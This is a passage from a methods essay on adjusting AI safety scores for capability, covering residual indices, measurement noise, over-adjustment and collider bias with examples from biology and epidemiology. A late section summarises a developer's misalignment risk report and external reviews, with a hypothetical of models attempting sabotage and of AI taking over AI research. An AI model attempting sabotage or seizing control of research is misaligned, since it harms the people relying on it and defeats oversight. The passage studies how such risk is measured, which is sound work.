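Here $M$ and $L$ are the cricket's mass and length, and $b$ is the slope of the reduced major axis, the steeper alternative to least squares. The table gives an F value and a p value for each factor. The F value compares the variation the factor explains with the variation left over, and the p value is the chance of an F at least that large if the factor had no effect.

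| Factor | Scaled mass index | Residual index | ANCOVA, both factors | ANCOVA, one factor at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | F = 2.01, p = 0.158 | F = 5.36, p = 0.022 | F = 1.29, p = 0.258 | F = 5.29, p = 0.023 |
| Diet | F = 1.28, p = 0.260 | F = 2.96, p = 0.087 | F = 132.4, p < 0.001 | F = 3.43, p = 0.066 |

Males were in better condition than females on the residual index. In the main ANCOVA, diet mattered a great deal and sex did not, while on the scaled mass index neither mattered. Kelly and colleagues think the ANCOVA result reflected only the larger size of the well-fed crickets, and they urge caution with both methods that use least squares.

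The last column, however, suggests that ANCOVA itself was not at fault. It comes from separate ANCOVAs that Kelly and colleagues ran as a preliminary check (they give t values, squared here for comparison). These results agree closely with the residual index and contradict the F of 132.4. Most likely, the software entered diet before length, which attributes to diet all the variation that the two both explain. Diet alone explains about 18% of the variation in body mass, and length explains about 75%, so entering diet first would give it an F of 120 to 130, close to the published figure. Chatlaong, Bentley and colleagues (2026) warn in passing, in *Analytical approaches to account for muscle size when evaluating strength*, that the group difference is adjusted for size only if group doesn't enter the model before size.

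The cricket data also allow a rough test of the bias formula. Sex was almost unrelated to length ($r^2$ of about 0.005), so the residual index should give nearly the same sex effect as ANCOVA, and it does. Diet had an $r^2$ of 0.18 with length. Because the standard error shrinks along with the estimate, F should fall by the same factor of $1 - r^2$, from 3.43 to about 2.8. The residual index gave 2.96.

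The scaled mass index differs for another reason. Its slope was 2.64, compared with 2.01 for least squares, so its predicted mass rises faster with length. Well-fed crickets were longer, so the steeper slope lowers their scores relative to the others. When Kelly and colleagues used a slope of 2.32, the F statistic for diet dropped to 0.001. The estimated benefit of a good diet therefore disappears at that slope, and at 2.64 it must have turned into a slight disadvantage.

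These results don't establish whether either index measures energy reserves. In a separate group of 189 crickets of the same species, the researchers extracted the fat and weighed it. Neither index predicted fat content across the whole group, with correlations of 0.06 for the scaled mass index and −0.12 for the residual index. Both predicted it moderately well in males but not in females. In a second species, the scaled mass index was negatively correlated with fat.

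### When the size measure is noisy

The examples so far have assumed that size is measured exactly. But a capability score contains noise, since a model might do slightly better or worse on different questions. Reliability is the share of a score's variance that isn't noise. Noise in capability flattens the fitted line, just as errors in body mass do. If the reliability is $\lambda$, the slope is $\lambda k$ instead of $k$.

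Subtracting a line that is too flat doesn't remove all of capability. Write the measured score as $C + u$, where $u$ is the noise, and leave out the factor $S$ for now. The residual is

$$kC + e - \lambda k(C + u) = (1 - \lambda)kC - \lambda k u + e$$

A fraction $1 - \lambda$ of capability's effect remains in the residuals. If safety rises by 0.5 points per point of true capability and the reliability $\lambda$ is 0.8, the fitted slope is 0.4. A model that is truly 40 points more capable than another will then have a residual about 4 points higher, even though it is no safer than its capability predicts. An analyst can't detect this by checking whether the residuals correlate with the measured capability score, because least squares guarantees that this correlation is zero even when the residuals still correlate with true capability.

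ANCOVA has this problem too. Suppose a method has no effect at all but correlates with true capability at $r$. With a noisy capability score in the regression, the method's coefficient comes out as

$$\frac{kr(1-\lambda)}{1 - \lambda r^2}$$

when the method and true capability are both standardized. With $r$ and $\lambda$ both at 0.8, this is about $0.33k$. A useless method would appear to do a third as much for safety as an equally large step up in capability. So when capable models are safer, noise can make a method that is common among them look good, whereas the residual index makes real effects look small. These errors might partly cancel in a particular study, but nobody should rely on that.

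The simplest way to correct the line, if the reliability is known, is to divide the fitted slope by it. Another correction uses a second measurement with independent noise. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* (2024) derives an estimate of this kind for schools, with pupils' socioeconomic status as the factor and a noisy test score as the control variable. An earlier test score helps separate the stable part of the later score from its noise. For language models, two capability scores from different sets of questions could be used the same way. Neither correction helps if the composite omits a relevant ability, such as planning.

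### When the residual is mostly noise

Subtracting the expected score also makes noise a larger share of the result, because it removes much of the real variation between models but leaves the noise from both tests.

To see by how much, standardize the measured safety score $Y$ and the measured capability score $X$, and call their reliabilities $\rho_y$ and $\rho_x$ and their correlation $r$. The residual is $Y - rX$, with a variance of $1 - r^2$. If the noise in the two tests is independent, it contributes $(1 - \rho_y) + r^2(1 - \rho_x)$ of that variance. What remains is real, so the reliability of the residual is

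$$\frac{\rho_y - 2r^2 + r^2\rho_x}{1 - r^2}$$

For two tests with a reliability of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8, the residual has a total variance of 0.36. Noise accounts for 0.164 of this and real differences for 0.196, so the residual's reliability is 0.54. If someone repeated both tests and the scores were normally distributed, about 86% of pairs of models would keep their order on the raw safety score, but only 68% would on the residual, compared with 50% by chance.

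There are much worse cases in psychology. Khng and Lee (2014), in *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents*, tested 178 pupils in Singapore by asking them to say how many symbols were on a screen. This is harder when the symbols are misleading digits, as in "222", than when they are asterisks. A pupil's time on the misleading trials, relative to the time expected from the asterisk trials, is meant to measure how well the pupil resists distraction.

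Both reaction times were reliable, at 0.91 and 0.93, but their correlation with each other was 0.92, and the residual had a reliability of only 0.05. When the researchers divided each reaction time by accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.71 and the reliability of the residual rose to 0.75, although the two new scores were no more reliable than the old ones. Khng and Lee note that a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. For a reliability of 0.05 that limit is about 0.22, so failing to find a connection is very weak evidence that none exists.

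The formula also shows that relative brain size in primates can be noisy. When body mass explains 90% of the variation in brain size and both measurements have a reliability of 0.98, the residual has a reliability of only 0.62.

Residuals aren't always unreliable. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* discusses difference scores, which are closely related to residuals. An example is a pupil's score after a course minus the score before it. If two tests each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the difference has a reliability of 0.5. But the paper accepts a recent counter-argument that difference scores can be quite reliable when the tests are good and people really change by different amounts.

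Reliability may also be low because the subjects differ little, rather than because the tests are poor. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that even a perfect measure of change can have a reliability near zero if there is almost no real variation in change. Similarly, if models of equal capability are all about equally safe, their residuals will be mostly noise, however good the benchmarks are, and should not be used to rank the models.

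### Scores for individuals

A residual may also contain less new information than expected, because it can correlate strongly with the measurement being adjusted. Researchers on ageing use residuals to measure "resilience", which is how much better a person's memory is than expected from the state of their brain. *Issues and recommendations for the residual approach to quantifying cognitive resilience* (Elman, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) calculated this score for 839 people with signs of Alzheimer's disease in the brain, some of whom still had normal cognition. Memory had a correlation of 0.56 with the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, while the resilience score had a correlation of 0.83 with memory.

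This is true of residuals in general. The correlation between a residual and the raw score is $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so the raw score explains more than half of the variance in the residual whenever $r$ is below about 0.71. The next table combines this with the reliability formula, again for two tests with reliabilities of 0.9.

| Correlation of safety with capability | Correlation of residual with raw safety | Reliability of residual |
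|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.05 |

Adjusting for capability is most useful when its correlation with the safety score is neither weak nor very strong. If the correlation is weak, the residual is close to the raw score, and if it is very strong, the residual is mostly noise. In the last row, where the two true scores are perfectly correlated, even the small reliable part of the residual is capability that the flattened line did not remove.

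Adding the raw memory score as a second predictor doesn't separate resilience from memory either. Elman and colleagues found that people with higher resilience scores declined more slowly, but when they added memory to the model, higher resilience scores predicted faster decline. Among people with equally good memory, a higher residual can only mean a more damaged brain. Elman and colleagues recommend against using residuals to measure resilience, but accept them as adjusted measurements, such as hippocampal volume corrected for head size, because nobody mistakes these for a separate trait.

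Chatlaong and colleagues take a similar position on muscle strength. To compare groups, they describe including muscle size in the regression as a covariate, which many researchers prefer to dividing strength by size. But a regression coefficient describes a difference between groups and doesn't give individuals scores. They write that if the model fits the data well, its residuals can provide those adjusted scores. García-Berthou and Freckleton criticize what researchers do with residuals after calculating them, so their criticisms don't rule out this use.

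The same review suggests how to make individual scores and group comparisons agree. Chatlaong and colleagues point out that comparing groups on a size-adjusted ratio gives the same difference as ANCOVA, provided that the exponent comes from a model that includes the groups. This holds when the comparison uses logarithms. The equivalent for the four models is to subtract 0.5 points of safety per point of capability, the slope from the joint regression, instead of 0.7. Fir and Hazel then score 40, Oak and Pine score 50, and the difference is the correct 10 points. However, this works only for factors the analyst included, and people will use a published score to study factors that nobody considered when fitting the line.

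Individual scores also need error margins. In the introduction's example, Ash's residual was ten points higher than Birch's. If the safety and capability tests both have a reliability of 0.9, noise gives each residual a standard deviation of about 5.9 points, even if we treat the fitted line as exact. The difference between two residuals then has a standard deviation of about 8.4 points, so noise alone could easily produce a ten-point lead.

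## Over-adjustment: when size is part of the effect

Better tests would make a residual less noisy, but even an exact residual can measure the wrong thing when capability is a mediator. Nutrition researchers have argued about a version of this over-adjustment since the 1980s.

### Total and direct effects

A method's total effect is all of the change in safety that it causes. Its direct effect is the part that doesn't come through capability. In symbols,

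$$C = aS + u$$

$$Y = dS + kC + e$$

Here $S$ is 1 for models trained with the method and 0 for the rest, $C$ is capability and $Y$ is the safety score. The method adds $a$ points of capability, each point of capability adds $k$ points of safety, and the method adds another $d$ points of safety by other routes. The terms $u$ and $e$ stand for everything else, which we assume is unrelated to the method, with $u$ and $e$ also unrelated to each other. Putting the first equation into the second gives

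$$Y = (d + ak)S + ku + e$$

A regression of safety on the method alone therefore estimates the total effect, $d + ak$. If capability is in the regression too, the method's coefficient is only the direct effect, $d$.

Suppose a method adds 8 points of capability, each worth half a point of safety, and also adds 2 points of safety directly. Its total effect on safety is 6 points, and its direct effect is 2. A residual score would also show only the 2 points. The line from the introduction predicts a safety score of 40 plus half of capability. If a model's capability rises from 40 to 48 and its safety score rises from 60 to 66, its residual goes from 0 to +2.

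Sometimes researchers want the direct effect. Geneticists who study type 2 diabetes, for example, may adjust for body mass index on purpose, to find genes that affect diabetes by routes other than body weight (Chen, 2026, *Conditional-prevalence correction for liability-scale analyses of covariate-adjusted binary GWAS*).

*Overadjustment Bias and Unnecessary Adjustment in Epidemiologic Studies* (Schisterman, Cole and Platt, 2009) defines over-adjustment bias as controlling for a mediator, or for something that a mediator causes, when estimating a total effect. Epidemiologists had previously used "over-adjustment" more loosely, often to mean adjusting for too many variables, but under this definition adjusting for even one such variable counts.

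### Adjusting for a stand-in

The second half of that definition matters for AI because nobody observes capability itself. A benchmark score is something that capability causes. Schisterman and colleagues work out what happens in this case, using a mediator $U$ that nobody measures and a measured stand-in $M$:

$$U = \beta_U E + \varepsilon_U, \qquad M = \beta_M U + \varepsilon_M, \qquad D = \beta_D U + \varepsilon_D$$

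$E$ is the exposure (the factor under study), $D$ is the outcome, and the three noise terms each have a variance of one. The whole effect of $E$ on $D$ goes through $U$, so the total effect is $\beta_D\beta_U$. If the analyst adjusts for $M$, the estimate becomes

$$\frac{\beta_D\beta_U}{1 + \beta_M^2}$$

The fraction that remains, $1/(1 + \beta_M^2)$, equals one minus the reliability of $M$ among cases with the same exposure. Adjusting for a capability score with a reliability of 0.8 in this sense removes 80% of the method's effect through capability. In the example above, the method's coefficient would be 2.8, which estimates neither the direct effect of 2 nor the total effect of 6.

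Schisterman and colleagues' own example uses records of about 10 million births in the United States from 1999 to 2001. Babies whose mothers reported smoking before pregnancy were 2.49 times as likely as other babies to die in their first 28 days. Adjusting for birth weight lowered this ratio to 2.03 and the number of extra deaths per 100,000 births from 274 to 228.

They assume that low birth weight doesn't itself kill babies. On this view, smoking harms the baby's development in the womb, which affects both its weight and its chances of survival, so birth weight stands in for development. Adjusting for birth weight then hides some of the deaths that smoking caused. But the drop in the estimate also fits confounding, and a researcher who didn't make this assumption could interpret it that way, since a common rule is to keep any covariate that noticeably changes the estimate.

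So researchers have to state what they think causes what, and few do. *Overadjustment bias in systematic reviews and meta-analyses of socio-economic inequalities in health* found that only four of 84 reviews clearly defined both their confounders and their mediators, and that two drew causal diagrams.

### Effects that look too large

Many epidemiologists have treated over-adjustment as a fairly harmless error because they expect it to make effects look smaller. Schisterman and colleagues wrote that it typically does, and later papers repeated this. *Not always towards the null* (Smit, Boroumand and colleagues, 2026) shows that it can also exaggerate an effect or reverse it.

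In the simulated data, education makes women less likely to smoke, which lowers their risk of breast cancer, but it raises the risk by more through other routes. In total, higher education raises the risk by 2 percentage points. Adjusting for smoking removes the protective route and increases the estimate to 13 points. In general, adjusting for a variable on one route exaggerates or reverses the total effect when that route works in the opposite direction to all the others combined.

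This could easily happen on a test like AgentHarm, where skill at carrying out tasks lowers the safety score. Suppose a training method raises an agent's safety score by 5 points by making it refuse more often, but also adds 15 points of capability, each of which lowers the safety score by 0.4 points. The total effect is a loss of 1 point, while the capability-adjusted effect is a gain of 5. A developer who relied on the adjusted figure would adopt a method that makes its agent slightly more harmful.

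### Unnecessary adjustment

Adjusting for some covariates doesn't bias the estimate and only changes its precision. Schisterman and colleagues call this unnecessary adjustment, though it can be useful. Suppose a developer measures the capability of its base models, then trains a random half of them with a safety method. The method can't have affected the capability score, but the score probably predicts safety. Including it in a linear regression therefore accounts for some of the variation in safety and gives a more precise estimate of the same total effect.

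Adjusting for a covariate that affects only which models get the method tends to make the estimate less precise. The preferences of the team that trained each model might be such a covariate, if those preferences had no other influence on safety. In logistic regression, the usual method for pass-or-fail outcomes, even adjusting for a good predictor of the outcome increases the standard error, and the coefficient then measures a slightly different quantity.

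More data reduces imprecision but not over-adjustment bias. Schisterman and colleagues recommend not controlling for anything the exposure affects. For a safety method, this means it is safe to adjust for capability measured before the training, but usually not for capability measured after it.

### Energy intake in nutrition

In nutrition, the size variable is total energy intake, the number of calories a person consumes. People who eat more sugar usually eat more of everything, and they also tend to differ in body size, so a raw correlation between sugar and blood glucose could reflect any of these things. In 1986 the epidemiologists Walter Willett and Meir Stampfer set out a method that uses residuals. Let $X$ be a person's calories from sugar and $T$ the person's total calories. The analyst first regresses $X$ on $T$, then relates the residual to the outcome:

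$$X' = X - (x_0 + x_1 T)$$

$$\text{glucose} = e_0 + e_1 X'$$

Unlike the ecologists' residual index, this takes size out of the factor instead of the outcome. By the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, the result is the same as from a single regression that includes total energy, which nutrition researchers call the standard model:

$$\text{glucose} = c_0 + c_1 X + c_2 T$$

So $e_1$ equals $c_1$, and the residual method is free of the bias that García-Berthou and Freckleton criticized. A third option, the energy partition model, replaces total energy with $R$, the calories from everything except sugar:

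$$\text{glucose} = b_0 + b_1 X + b_2 R$$

This looks like a small change. But $R$ is $T - X$, so we can rewrite the equation as

$$\text{glucose} = b_0 + (b_1 - b_2)X + b_2 T$$

This is the standard model, with $c_1 = b_1 - b_2$. The partition model estimates the effect of adding 100 kcal of sugar to an unchanged diet. The standard model holds total calories fixed, so its sugar coefficient estimates the effect of replacing 100 kcal of other food with sugar.

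Tomova, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Adjustment for energy intake in nutritional research*, tested these models on simulated diets made up of seven nutrients. They set the true effects in advance so that an extra 100 kcal of sugar raises fasting blood glucose by 5.0 mg/dL and an extra 100 kcal of other food raises it by 3.0 on average. Replacing 100 kcal of other food with sugar therefore raises it by 2.0. They ran 100,000 simulations of 1,000 people each, with and without a hidden factor that affected how much people ate of every nutrient. The table gives the median estimates in mg/dL per 100 kcal.

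| Model | What it estimates | True value | No hidden factor | Hidden factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Adding sugar | 5.00 | 5.00 | 8.22 |
| Energy partition | Adding sugar | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.49 |
| Standard | Swapping in sugar | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Residual | Swapping in sugar | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| All components | Adding sugar | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| All components | Swapping in sugar | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

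The estimates of 5.00 and 1.94 are both nearly right, but they are for different quantities. A reader who saw only the two numbers might think that two studies disagreed about sugar. Tomova and colleagues warn that meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, rarely distinguish between these quantities.

The all-components model gets both answers right because it gives each nutrient its own term:

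$$\text{glucose} = f_0 + f_1 X + f_2 Z_2 + \dots + f_7 Z_7$$

The effect of adding sugar is $f_1$. To get the effect of swapping, the analyst subtracts from $f_1$ the average of the other six coefficients, weighted by each nutrient's share of the non-sugar calories. The other models treat a calorie of fibre and a calorie of alcohol as the same, so even without a hidden factor, the standard model's single coefficient for all other food is about 3.06 instead of 3.0, and the model gives 1.94 instead of 2.00. Tomova and colleagues call this error composite variable bias.

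There is also a nutrient density model, which uses sugar's share of total calories:

$$\text{glucose} = d_0 + d_1\frac{X}{T}$$

The coefficient on $X/T$ has no clear meaning, because $X/T$ changes when sugar or anything else in the diet changes. The closest target is the swapping effect, which is 0.40 mg/dL for each percentage point of calories from sugar. Without the hidden factor, the model's estimate was 0.14. Adding total energy as a covariate raised the estimate to 0.35.

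Whether to estimate an adding effect or a swapping effect depends on the decision it will inform. *Tolerable upper intake level for dietary sugars* advises researchers to consider whether energy intake confounds or mediates the relationship between a nutrient and a disease. If people who drink more lemonade don't eat less of other things, the extra calories are part of lemonade's effect, and a government considering a tax on lemonade should count them. A manufacturer that wants to replace the sugar in a biscuit with the same number of calories from starch needs a swapping effect, ideally that of replacing sugar with starch specifically.

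### A method that improves understanding

Language models can do harm just by misunderstanding what someone wants. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to delete all backups more than a year old, except those its lawyers have marked. An agent that misses the exception destroys evidence. If a new training method makes such mistakes rarer, the same improvement will probably raise the model's scores on capability benchmarks, since these also reward doing exactly what the question asks.

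With the numbers from the earlier example, the method adds 6 points of safety, and adjusting for capability removes 4 of them. To the company, those 4 points are as real as the other 2, because they represent backups that the agent didn't delete.

There is a good case for deleting them anyway. Ren and colleagues want safety research to produce differential safety progress, meaning technical improvements that raise safety disproportionately compared with a system's other properties. They think it should make models safer than standard development would. Developers have strong commercial reasons to increase capability, so any safety that comes with capability should arrive without help from safety researchers. They ask what makes aligning models with human preferences a distinct safety problem if larger models and more training data already improve the scores.

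They also worry about misleading claims. In ordinary computing, people can easily tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security were as closely linked as capability and safety are in AI, a company could present work on faster machines as security research.

Much of this disagreement arises because people compare the method with different alternatives. The company with the backups compares an agent trained with the method to the same agent trained without it, so it needs the total effect. Ren and colleagues compare the method with the improvement that further scaling (training larger models on more data) would bring anyway.

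These comparisons can favour different methods. Suppose method A adds 8 points of capability and 6 points of safety, 4 of them through the capability gain, while method B adds 4 points of safety, none through capability. A developer who has time to use only one method before releasing a model next month should choose A. A funder who expects scaling to produce the same capability gain within a year should prefer B, because A would then add only 2 points of safety beyond what scaling provides. The funder's argument is weaker for small, cheap models that may never reach that capability by scaling, and it leaves out any harm that A prevents during the year.

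The funder's question isn't quite the same as asking for the direct effect, either. A point of capability gained by understanding instructions better may do more for safety than a point gained by knowing more chemistry. Let $k_m$ be the safety that comes with each capability point from the method, and $k_s$ the safety that comes with each point from scaling. The gain beyond scaling is then

$$d + a(k_m - k_s)$$

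The gain beyond scaling equals the direct effect only if $k_m$ and $k_s$ are the same. If $k_m$ is 1 and $k_s$ is 0.5, the total effect of the method is 10 points, the direct effect is still 2, and the gain beyond scaling is 6. A residual can measure the gain beyond scaling fairly well if the line is fitted to models that differ only in scale. Eight more points of capability raise the expected safety score by 4, and the observed score rises by 10, so the residual rises by 6.

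The direct effect is harder to estimate. A composite capability score combines chemistry and instruction-following into one number, just as total energy combines fibre and alcohol. An analyst could give each benchmark its own term, as in the all-components model, but there are few chat models to fit it to. Ren and colleagues used 12 capability benchmarks and 26 chat models, so a regression with all 12 benchmarks, the method and an intercept would leave only 12 degrees of freedom. Estimating the direct effect also requires that no unmeasured factor, such as training data quality, affects both capability and safety. If one did, capability would be a collider.

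So a method may still have made models safer even if the gain left after adjusting for capability is small, and a large total gain isn't enough to show that the work was worth funding as safety research.

### When low capability keeps the risk low

Regulators need estimates of absolute risk, such as how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains such an assessment for misalignment. It first argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, then addresses how likely they are to be misaligned and whether safeguards would limit the harm. Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

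Three METR researchers reviewed the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They call their review relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. METR says that Anthropic redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change before publication.

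A capability-adjusted score would remove the main reason for that judgement. Suppose two models each have a 1% chance of attempting serious sabotage, but the weaker model would succeed in one attempt out of 1,000 and the stronger in one out of five. The chance of successful sabotage is then 0.001% for the weaker model and 0.2% for the stronger, or 200 times as high. A perfect measure of propensity alone would give both models the same score. The problem is even clearer for tests of hazardous knowledge, on which a model counts as safer if it knows less about making weapons.

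Still, the METR finding is also a reason to measure propensity separately, because protection that depends on limited capability won't last if capability keeps growing. In November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risks of AI systems taking over AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Limits on capability are also becoming harder to demonstrate. According to the August commentary, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models score too close to the top for the tests to show what they can't do.

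In the sabotage example, a developer that replaced the weaker model with the stronger one would have to cut the chance of an attempt from 1% to 0.005% to keep the risk the same. A good capability-adjusted score could help show whether propensity was falling, but the developer couldn't work out how far it had to fall without knowing how capable the new model was.

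## Collider bias: how adjustment creates false associations

Adjusting for a collider can create an association between unrelated things, unlike adjusting for a mediator, which hides part of a real effect. In most studies nobody can be sure that a surprising association is false, so in *A Robust Example of Collider Bias in a Genetic Association Study*, Day, Loh and colleagues (2016) deliberately produced one that had to be false.

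### Genes that seem to affect a person's sex

They used data from 142,630 people in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Earlier research had linked 697 genetic variants (places where people's DNA differs) to height, and the data included 694 of them. None of these variants is on the sex chromosomes (X and Y), so they should be equally common in men and women.

No variant was associated with sex at genome-wide significance (p < 5 × 10⁻⁸). Geneticists use this strict threshold because they test so many variants at once. At the ordinary 5% level, 27 of the 694 variants were associated with sex, fewer than the roughly 35 expected by chance.

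Day and colleagues then added height as a covariate, and 222 of the 694 variants reached genome-wide significance. For one variant near the gene HMGA2, the p value fell from 0.99 to 3 × 10⁻³⁴.

This happens because sex and the variants both affect height. If a man and a woman are both 175 cm tall, the woman probably inherited more of the variants that make people taller, because 175 cm is an ordinary height for a man but tall for a woman. Adjusting for height means comparing men and women of the same height, among whom the women tend to have more of these variants. The same thing happened with the children's shoe sizes in the introduction. The association is real among people of equal height, but none of the variants influences sex.

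The size of each false association matched the variant's effect on height almost perfectly. Outside the regions already linked to height, every variant that reached significance also had strong evidence of an association with height. Day and colleagues conclude that a variant is at risk of a false association only if it is associated with the covariate, and they recommend looking at the unadjusted results as well. Here, a p value of 0.99 before adjustment would have been a clear warning. A larger sample would have made more of the false associations significant.

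### The general formula

Geneticists often adjust one body measurement for another. The best-known case is adjusting the waist-hip ratio, which is waist circumference divided by hip circumference, for body mass index (BMI). The waist-hip ratio reflects where the body stores fat, while BMI reflects roughly how much fat there is. Researchers make this adjustment when they want to find genes that affect where fat is stored but not how much there is.

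In 2015 Aschard and colleagues worked out what this adjustment does to a variant's estimated effect. Winkler, Günther and colleagues (2018), in *A joint view on genetic variants for adiposity differentiates subtypes*, give the result as

$$b_{\text{adjusted}} = b_{\text{WHR}} - r\,b_{\text{BMI}}$$

Here $b_{\text{WHR}}$ and $b_{\text{BMI}}$ are the variant's effects on the waist-hip ratio and on BMI, in standard deviations, and $r$ is the correlation between the two measurements, about 0.5. Suppose a variant raises BMI by 0.10 standard deviations and has no effect on the waist-hip ratio. Its adjusted effect is then −0.05, and a large enough study would report that the variant is associated with a slimmer waist.

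The −0.05 figure is correct as a description, because people with the variant do have a lower waist-hip ratio than other people of the same BMI. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the variant changes where the body stores fat.

The formula also applies to a safety residual. If the correlation between capability and safety is 0.5, a training method that raises capability by 0.10 standard deviations and leaves safety unchanged lowers the residual by 0.05.

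Whether this counts as a bias depends on why the two measurements are correlated. Let $k$ be the effect of BMI on the waist-hip ratio, $q$ the part of the correlation that comes from hidden common causes, such as hormones, and $d$ the variant's direct effect. Then $r$ is $k + q$ (ignoring the variant's own tiny contribution), the variant's total effect on the waist-hip ratio is $d + k\,b_{\text{BMI}}$, and

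$$b_{\text{adjusted}} = d + k\,b_{\text{BMI}} - (k + q)\,b_{\text{BMI}} = d - q\,b_{\text{BMI}}$$

If there are no hidden common causes, $q$ is zero and the adjustment gives exactly the direct effect. Otherwise, the bias is $-q\,b_{\text{BMI}}$, which grows with the variant's effect on BMI. *Adjusting for collider bias in genetic association studies using instrumental variable methods* (Cai, Hartley and colleagues, 2022) uses a relationship of the same form, in which the adjusted effect is the direct effect plus a constant times the variant's effect on the covariate.

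### How large the bias is in practice

The bias has turned out to be small for the waist-hip ratio. Winkler and colleagues examined 53 variants that researchers had found by adjusting for BMI. All 53 also had some association with the unadjusted waist-hip ratio, and this held up in a separate sample of 336,107 people, so none had been detected only because of its effect on BMI. However, 24 of them affected BMI in the opposite direction, and by the formula, adjustment makes such variants easier to detect. A trait "adjusted for BMI" can therefore still share genetic variants with BMI.

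*Meta-analysis of genome-wide association studies for body fat distribution* (Pulit, Stoneman and colleagues, 2018) reached a similar conclusion with nearly 700,000 people. It found 346 regions of the genome associated with the adjusted ratio, and in 311 of them the leading variant had a stronger effect on the unadjusted waist-hip ratio than on BMI. A variant in the gene FTO has the largest known effect on BMI of any common variant, so it should be the most exposed to bias. It was very strongly associated with the unadjusted ratio (p = 4 × 10⁻¹¹⁸) but not with the adjusted one (p = 0.40). A large bias would probably have made its effect on the adjusted ratio negative.

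Cai and colleagues estimated the constant using up to 143,000 variants. When they restricted the analysis to variants with clear effects on BMI, most estimates fell between −0.04 and −0.09, although one method gave values as low as −0.22. With a constant of −0.09, the variant that raises BMI by 0.10 standard deviations has a bias of only −0.009. Correcting for this bias barely changed the estimates for Pulit and colleagues' 346 variants.

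The bias isn't always small, though. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Collider bias correction for multiple covariates in GWAS*, also found little bias in the waist-hip ratio, where correction reduced the number of significant regions from 47 to 42, mostly by making the estimates noisier. They then looked at a study of BMI that had adjusted for composites of 249 blood chemistry measurements. With five composites as covariates, 417 of the 558 variants that were significant before correction no longer were afterwards, and 267 of those 417 were associated with the composites. The extra noise explains some of these losses too, but the estimated effects also moved towards zero.

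The researchers who adjusted for blood chemistry wanted to remove unrelated variation in BMI so they could detect more genes, not to find direct effects. This is safe when the factor under study can't affect the covariate, as with a capability score measured before safety training, but genes do affect blood chemistry.

Bias can cause further problems when other people reuse adjusted results. Hartwig, Tilling and colleagues (2021), in *Bias in two-sample Mendelian randomization when using heritable covariable-adjusted summary associations*, studied a method that uses genetic variants as natural experiments. For example, if variants that widen the waist also raise blood pressure, a wide waist may be a cause of high blood pressure. In one analysis of real data, the estimated effect of waist circumference on blood pressure changed direction when the waist data had been adjusted for BMI. Hartwig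 and colleagues advise against using adjusted data for this purpose in general. People who reuse capability-adjusted safety scores to study what makes models safe would face a similar risk.

### The birth-weight paradox

Epidemiologists met this kind of puzzle long before geneticists did. Babies whose mothers smoke die more often than other babies. But about sixty years ago Jacob Yerushalmy, an American biostatistician, found that among babies with low birth weights, those of smokers died less often. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, the pattern reverses at about 3,000 g, above which smokers' babies do worse. Similar reversals appear when researchers compare twins with single babies, or babies of older mothers with those of younger ones.

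In 2006 Hernández-Díaz and colleagues proposed that smoking appears to protect small babies because birth weight is a collider. Smoking makes babies smaller, but so do much more dangerous problems, such as birth defects. Smoking may be the only reason a smoker's baby is small, so a small baby whose mother didn't smoke is more likely to have one of these other problems.

Suppose that 2% of babies have a serious defect, whether or not the mother smokes. The defect always causes low weight and kills a quarter of the babies who have it. Among all other babies, smoking makes low weight more common and doubles the risk of death from 0.5% to 1%, whatever the baby's weight.

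| Babies | Mother doesn't smoke | Mother smokes |
|---|---|---|
| Low weight, with defect | 50 die of 200 | 50 die of 200 |
| Low weight, no defect | 1 dies of 200 | 8 die of 800 |
| Normal weight | 48 die of 9,600 | 90 die of 9,000 |
| **All low-weight babies** | 51 of 400 (12.8%) | 58 of 1,000 (5.8%) |
| **All babies** | 99 of 10,000 (1.0%) | 148 of 10,000 (1.5%) |

Smoking doesn't help any baby in this table, yet smokers' low-weight babies die at less than half the rate of other low-weight babies. With the other numbers unchanged, they would still have a lower death rate as long as the defect killed more than about 2% of the babies who have it.

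It would also be wrong to say that smoking protects low-weight babies, even if it harms babies in general. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024), in *Collider stratification bias II*, stress that estimates with this bias don't describe a causal relationship in any population, including the one that produced them. In the table, smoking doubles the risk for low-weight babies without the defect and makes no difference to those with it.

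Nancy Krieger and George Davey Smith question this explanation of the paradox, which is one of three examples in their critique of causal diagrams, the drawings of arrows between causes and effects that epidemiologists use to identify colliders. Daniel, De Stavola and Vansteelandt (2017) reply in *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* that most of the criticism rests on misconceptions, and they count the low-birth-weight paradox among the problems on which the formal approach has given new insight. Davey Smith evidently doesn't reject the idea of collider bias itself, since he co-wrote the blood-pressure study above.

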